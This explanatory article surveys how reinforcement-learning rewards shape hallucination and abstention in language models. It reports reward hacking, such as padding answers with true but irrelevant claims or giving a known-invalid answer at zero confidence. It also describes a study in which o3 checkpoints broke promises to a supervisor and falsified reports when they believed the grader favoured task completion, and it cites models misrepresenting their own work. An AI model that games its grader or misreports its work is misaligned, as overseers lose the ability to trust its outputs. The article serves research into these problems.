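| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
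| Precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version rewarded for precision and detail had the best precision and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that it had added general statements that were true but less relevant. This is clear reward hacking, but it produced text that was accurate and unhelpful. Unsupported claims fell by about half, which is good evidence that optimising a flawed score doesn't have to make text less factual.

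Adding the quality term largely fixed the problem. A high weight on detail brought part of it back and raised unsupported claims to 17.0 per answer, still below the starting model's 22.1.

Chen and colleagues also warn that rewarding precision tends to shorten answers. This happened before reinforcement learning, when they trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers. Precision rose to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell by a quarter, to 17.5 per answer. During reinforcement learning, that number increased even when precision was the only reward. The extra 1 in the reward's denominator may have helped, since an answer consisting of one true claim scores only 0.5 and one consisting of ten true claims scores 0.91.

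These results depend on VeriScore, which supplied both the reward and the final test, although the test used different models to extract and check the claims. Chen and colleagues did not have the answers checked by hand, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. Claims that VeriScore wrongly accepts could therefore have become more common without anyone noticing.

The alternatives also have problems. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses two rewards for comparison, Chen's and a pass-or-fail reward that checks the answer against retrieved documents. If an answer passes only when every claim is supported, and each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, an answer with 40 claims passes 45% of the time and one with 10 claims passes 82% of the time. Such a reward strongly favours short answers unless something else, such as the KL penalty, counteracts it.

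Slow checking is another obstacle. According to *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), checking an answer step by step takes 235 seconds with VeriScore and 198 seconds with FActScore, a similar method that makes about 52 searches. Chen and colleagues cut the time to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel on a large cluster. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* instead proposes a reward that takes 57 seconds and needs no searches. This reward combines checklists prepared in advance with trained reward models, so it may reintroduce scorer errors that a generator can learn to exploit.

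### Why guessing pays

When a question has one right answer, a program can usually check it reliably, but the grading can still encourage false statements. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most tests of language models reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. A generator whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can expect

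$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If wrong answers lose no points, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right beats "I don't know". If wrong answers lose 3 points, the threshold is 75%. At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so the generator should abstain. At 90%, it is $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$, so it should answer.

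If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", it must deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above $t$. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but might give more to a passable answer containing false statements.

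They recommend that the main tests penalise wrong answers and that each question state how confident a model should be before answering. They argue that separate hallucination tests have little influence when most of the prominent tests reward guessing. Without a stated threshold, a model that often declines to answer and one that usually guesses make different trade-offs, and neither is best in general. School exams have faced the same problem, and the American SAT used to deduct points for wrong answers.

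There are several possible objections:

- The argument identifies the best strategy for a test but doesn't show that models learned to guess because of such tests. Developers may only use the scores to choose between finished models, which is a weaker form of pressure than training on them.
- Later training can also remove falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which preference training reduced the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.
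- A stated penalty helps only if the generator can tell what it knows. One that is 90% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time will still answer, and lose an average of 0.6 points on each when errors cost 3.
- A model that can search the web may seem to have less need to guess. Kalai and colleagues reply that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

They also concede that three grades are too few. A slightly wrong date and a dangerous medical error would receive the same penalty, and a long biography with one false detail would count as wrong. Even so, a penalty for wrong answers encourages the generator to abstain, which right-or-wrong grading doesn't.

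### Lost refusals

If a reward gives no credit for abstaining, training on it should make refusals rarer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved results on reasoning tests but made models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. Its remedy is to add artificial mathematics problems that can't be solved, so that the model sometimes earns its reward by refusing.

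Chen and colleagues found that two models trained to reason at length before answering had lower precision in long factual answers than their counterparts without this training. DeepSeek-R1's precision was 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B's was 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming had neglected factual accuracy. The models' developers may have changed other things as well, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward.

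*TruthRL* (2025) gives stronger evidence by comparing two rewards. The first scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, while the second scores "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −1. The model quickly stopped abstaining almost entirely under the first reward but continued to abstain on some questions under the second.

The difference arises because the baseline in this training is the average score of several answers to the same question. Suppose one of four answers is "I don't know" and the others are wrong. Under the right-or-wrong reward, all four score the same, so the model learns nothing from them. If two of the four are right, "I don't know" scores below average and becomes less likely. This reward can therefore make abstaining less likely but never more likely.

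Under the three-way reward, which gives 1 point for a right answer, the first group averages −0.75, so "I don't know" scores 0.75 above average. The second group has two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention. Its average is 0.25, so "I don't know" scores 0.25 below average and the wrong answer scores 1.25 below. The model should therefore learn to abstain when its answers are all wrong and to answer when they are often right. *TruthRL* reports both trends during training.

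This supports Kalai's argument for rewards used in training, which directly shape the model's behaviour. The size of the penalty still matters. A 1-point penalty for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence. That threshold may be reasonable for a quiz but is much too low for a drug dose.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach lets the generator answer every question but requires it to state how confident it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes RLCR, a form of reinforcement learning in which the generator gives an answer $y$ and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

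$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. For an answer with a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p\,(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the chance of being right $p$, where the reward is $p^2$. A generator with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.36 if it states 60% confidence but only 0.20 if it states 100%. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the generator also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

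The exact form of the penalty matters a great deal. A logarithmic penalty also makes accurate confidence the best choice for any given answer. But its expected reward at $q = p$ is

$$p + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is negative when $p$ is below about 65%. A generator can then do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which earns exactly 0. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the Brier score prevents this because its penalty can never exceed 1.

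*Beyond Binary Rewards* confirmed the difference on a toy prediction task that also allowed an answer known to be invalid. With the Brier score, the generator got 34.4% of predictions right and had a calibration error of 0.02. With the logarithmic penalty, it gave the invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. Its accuracy and calibration error were both 0, so it would have looked perfect if judged on calibration alone.

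RLCR addresses the mismatch between accuracy and confidence that can follow preference training, but it doesn't stop a generator from guessing. An answer given with honest confidence $p$ earns an average reward of $p^2$, so even a guess with 5% confidence earns slightly more than nothing. False guesses remain in the text, so readers benefit only if they see the confidence rating or if the developer hides answers with confidence below a threshold.

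### Learning what the grader wants

Training on checked answers may teach a model to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Such a model would behave honestly while it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but might stop when it believed otherwise. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved at different points during reinforcement learning and had received no safety training.

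The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of made-up documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no examples to imitate.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete a programming task.

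| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 late. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar change. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read the documents, so most of the effect came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. A reward for honesty can therefore be very effective if the model believes it applies.

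Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

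The evidence is limited because all four saved versions came from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The increase was weaker and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. A broken promise is a deliberate deception, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning causes ordinary factual mistakes.

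It matters for factual rewards because a model that has learned to satisfy its grader has no incentive to be accurate where the grader can't detect errors. Højmark and colleagues found that training a model to cheat on programming tests greatly strengthened its tendency to satisfy the grader. In one comparison, changing the grader's supposed preference shifted the style of the open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points before such training and by 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 to 15 points.

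### Hallucination rates in 2026

Developers' own documents from 2026 report fewer false statements in some newer models but not in others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the flagged errors. The improvement was largest when the models did little reasoning before answering.

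OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors, so the results don't reflect the error rates users would normally see. Choosing conversations in which earlier models made mistakes can also favour a newer model. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but not the same ones. A test made up of the questions the first model got wrong would make the second look far better, even though they are equally reliable. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the document gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*, 2026).

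OpenAI also measured how often models made false statements about their own work. In programming tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. Both ratios compare the models at their maximum reasoning effort.

A percentage reduction doesn't show how many false claims remain. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial questions. That could mean a fall from 20 false claims per hundred answers to 9.5, or from 2 to about 1. The number of false claims can also fall because answers make fewer claims overall.

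Anthropic's results show how much a model's error rate depends on when it abstains. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's document on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gave wrong answers to 12.1% of questions in a multilingual test and said it was unsure on 55.2%, which leaves 32.7% right. Of the questions it answered, it therefore got about 27% wrong.

By contrast, Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. A test that counted only right answers would have shown an improvement.

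The same split appears in an outside comparison by the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for recalling facts but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have declined. Kalai's argument would predict this result for a knowledgeable model that guesses too readily, but the rankings don't show why it guesses.

None of these rates isolates the effect of a reward, because developers change many things between models. OpenAI, for example, attributes Astra's better alignment to a range of changes, from the data used in its first stage of training to the grading used in reinforcement learning.
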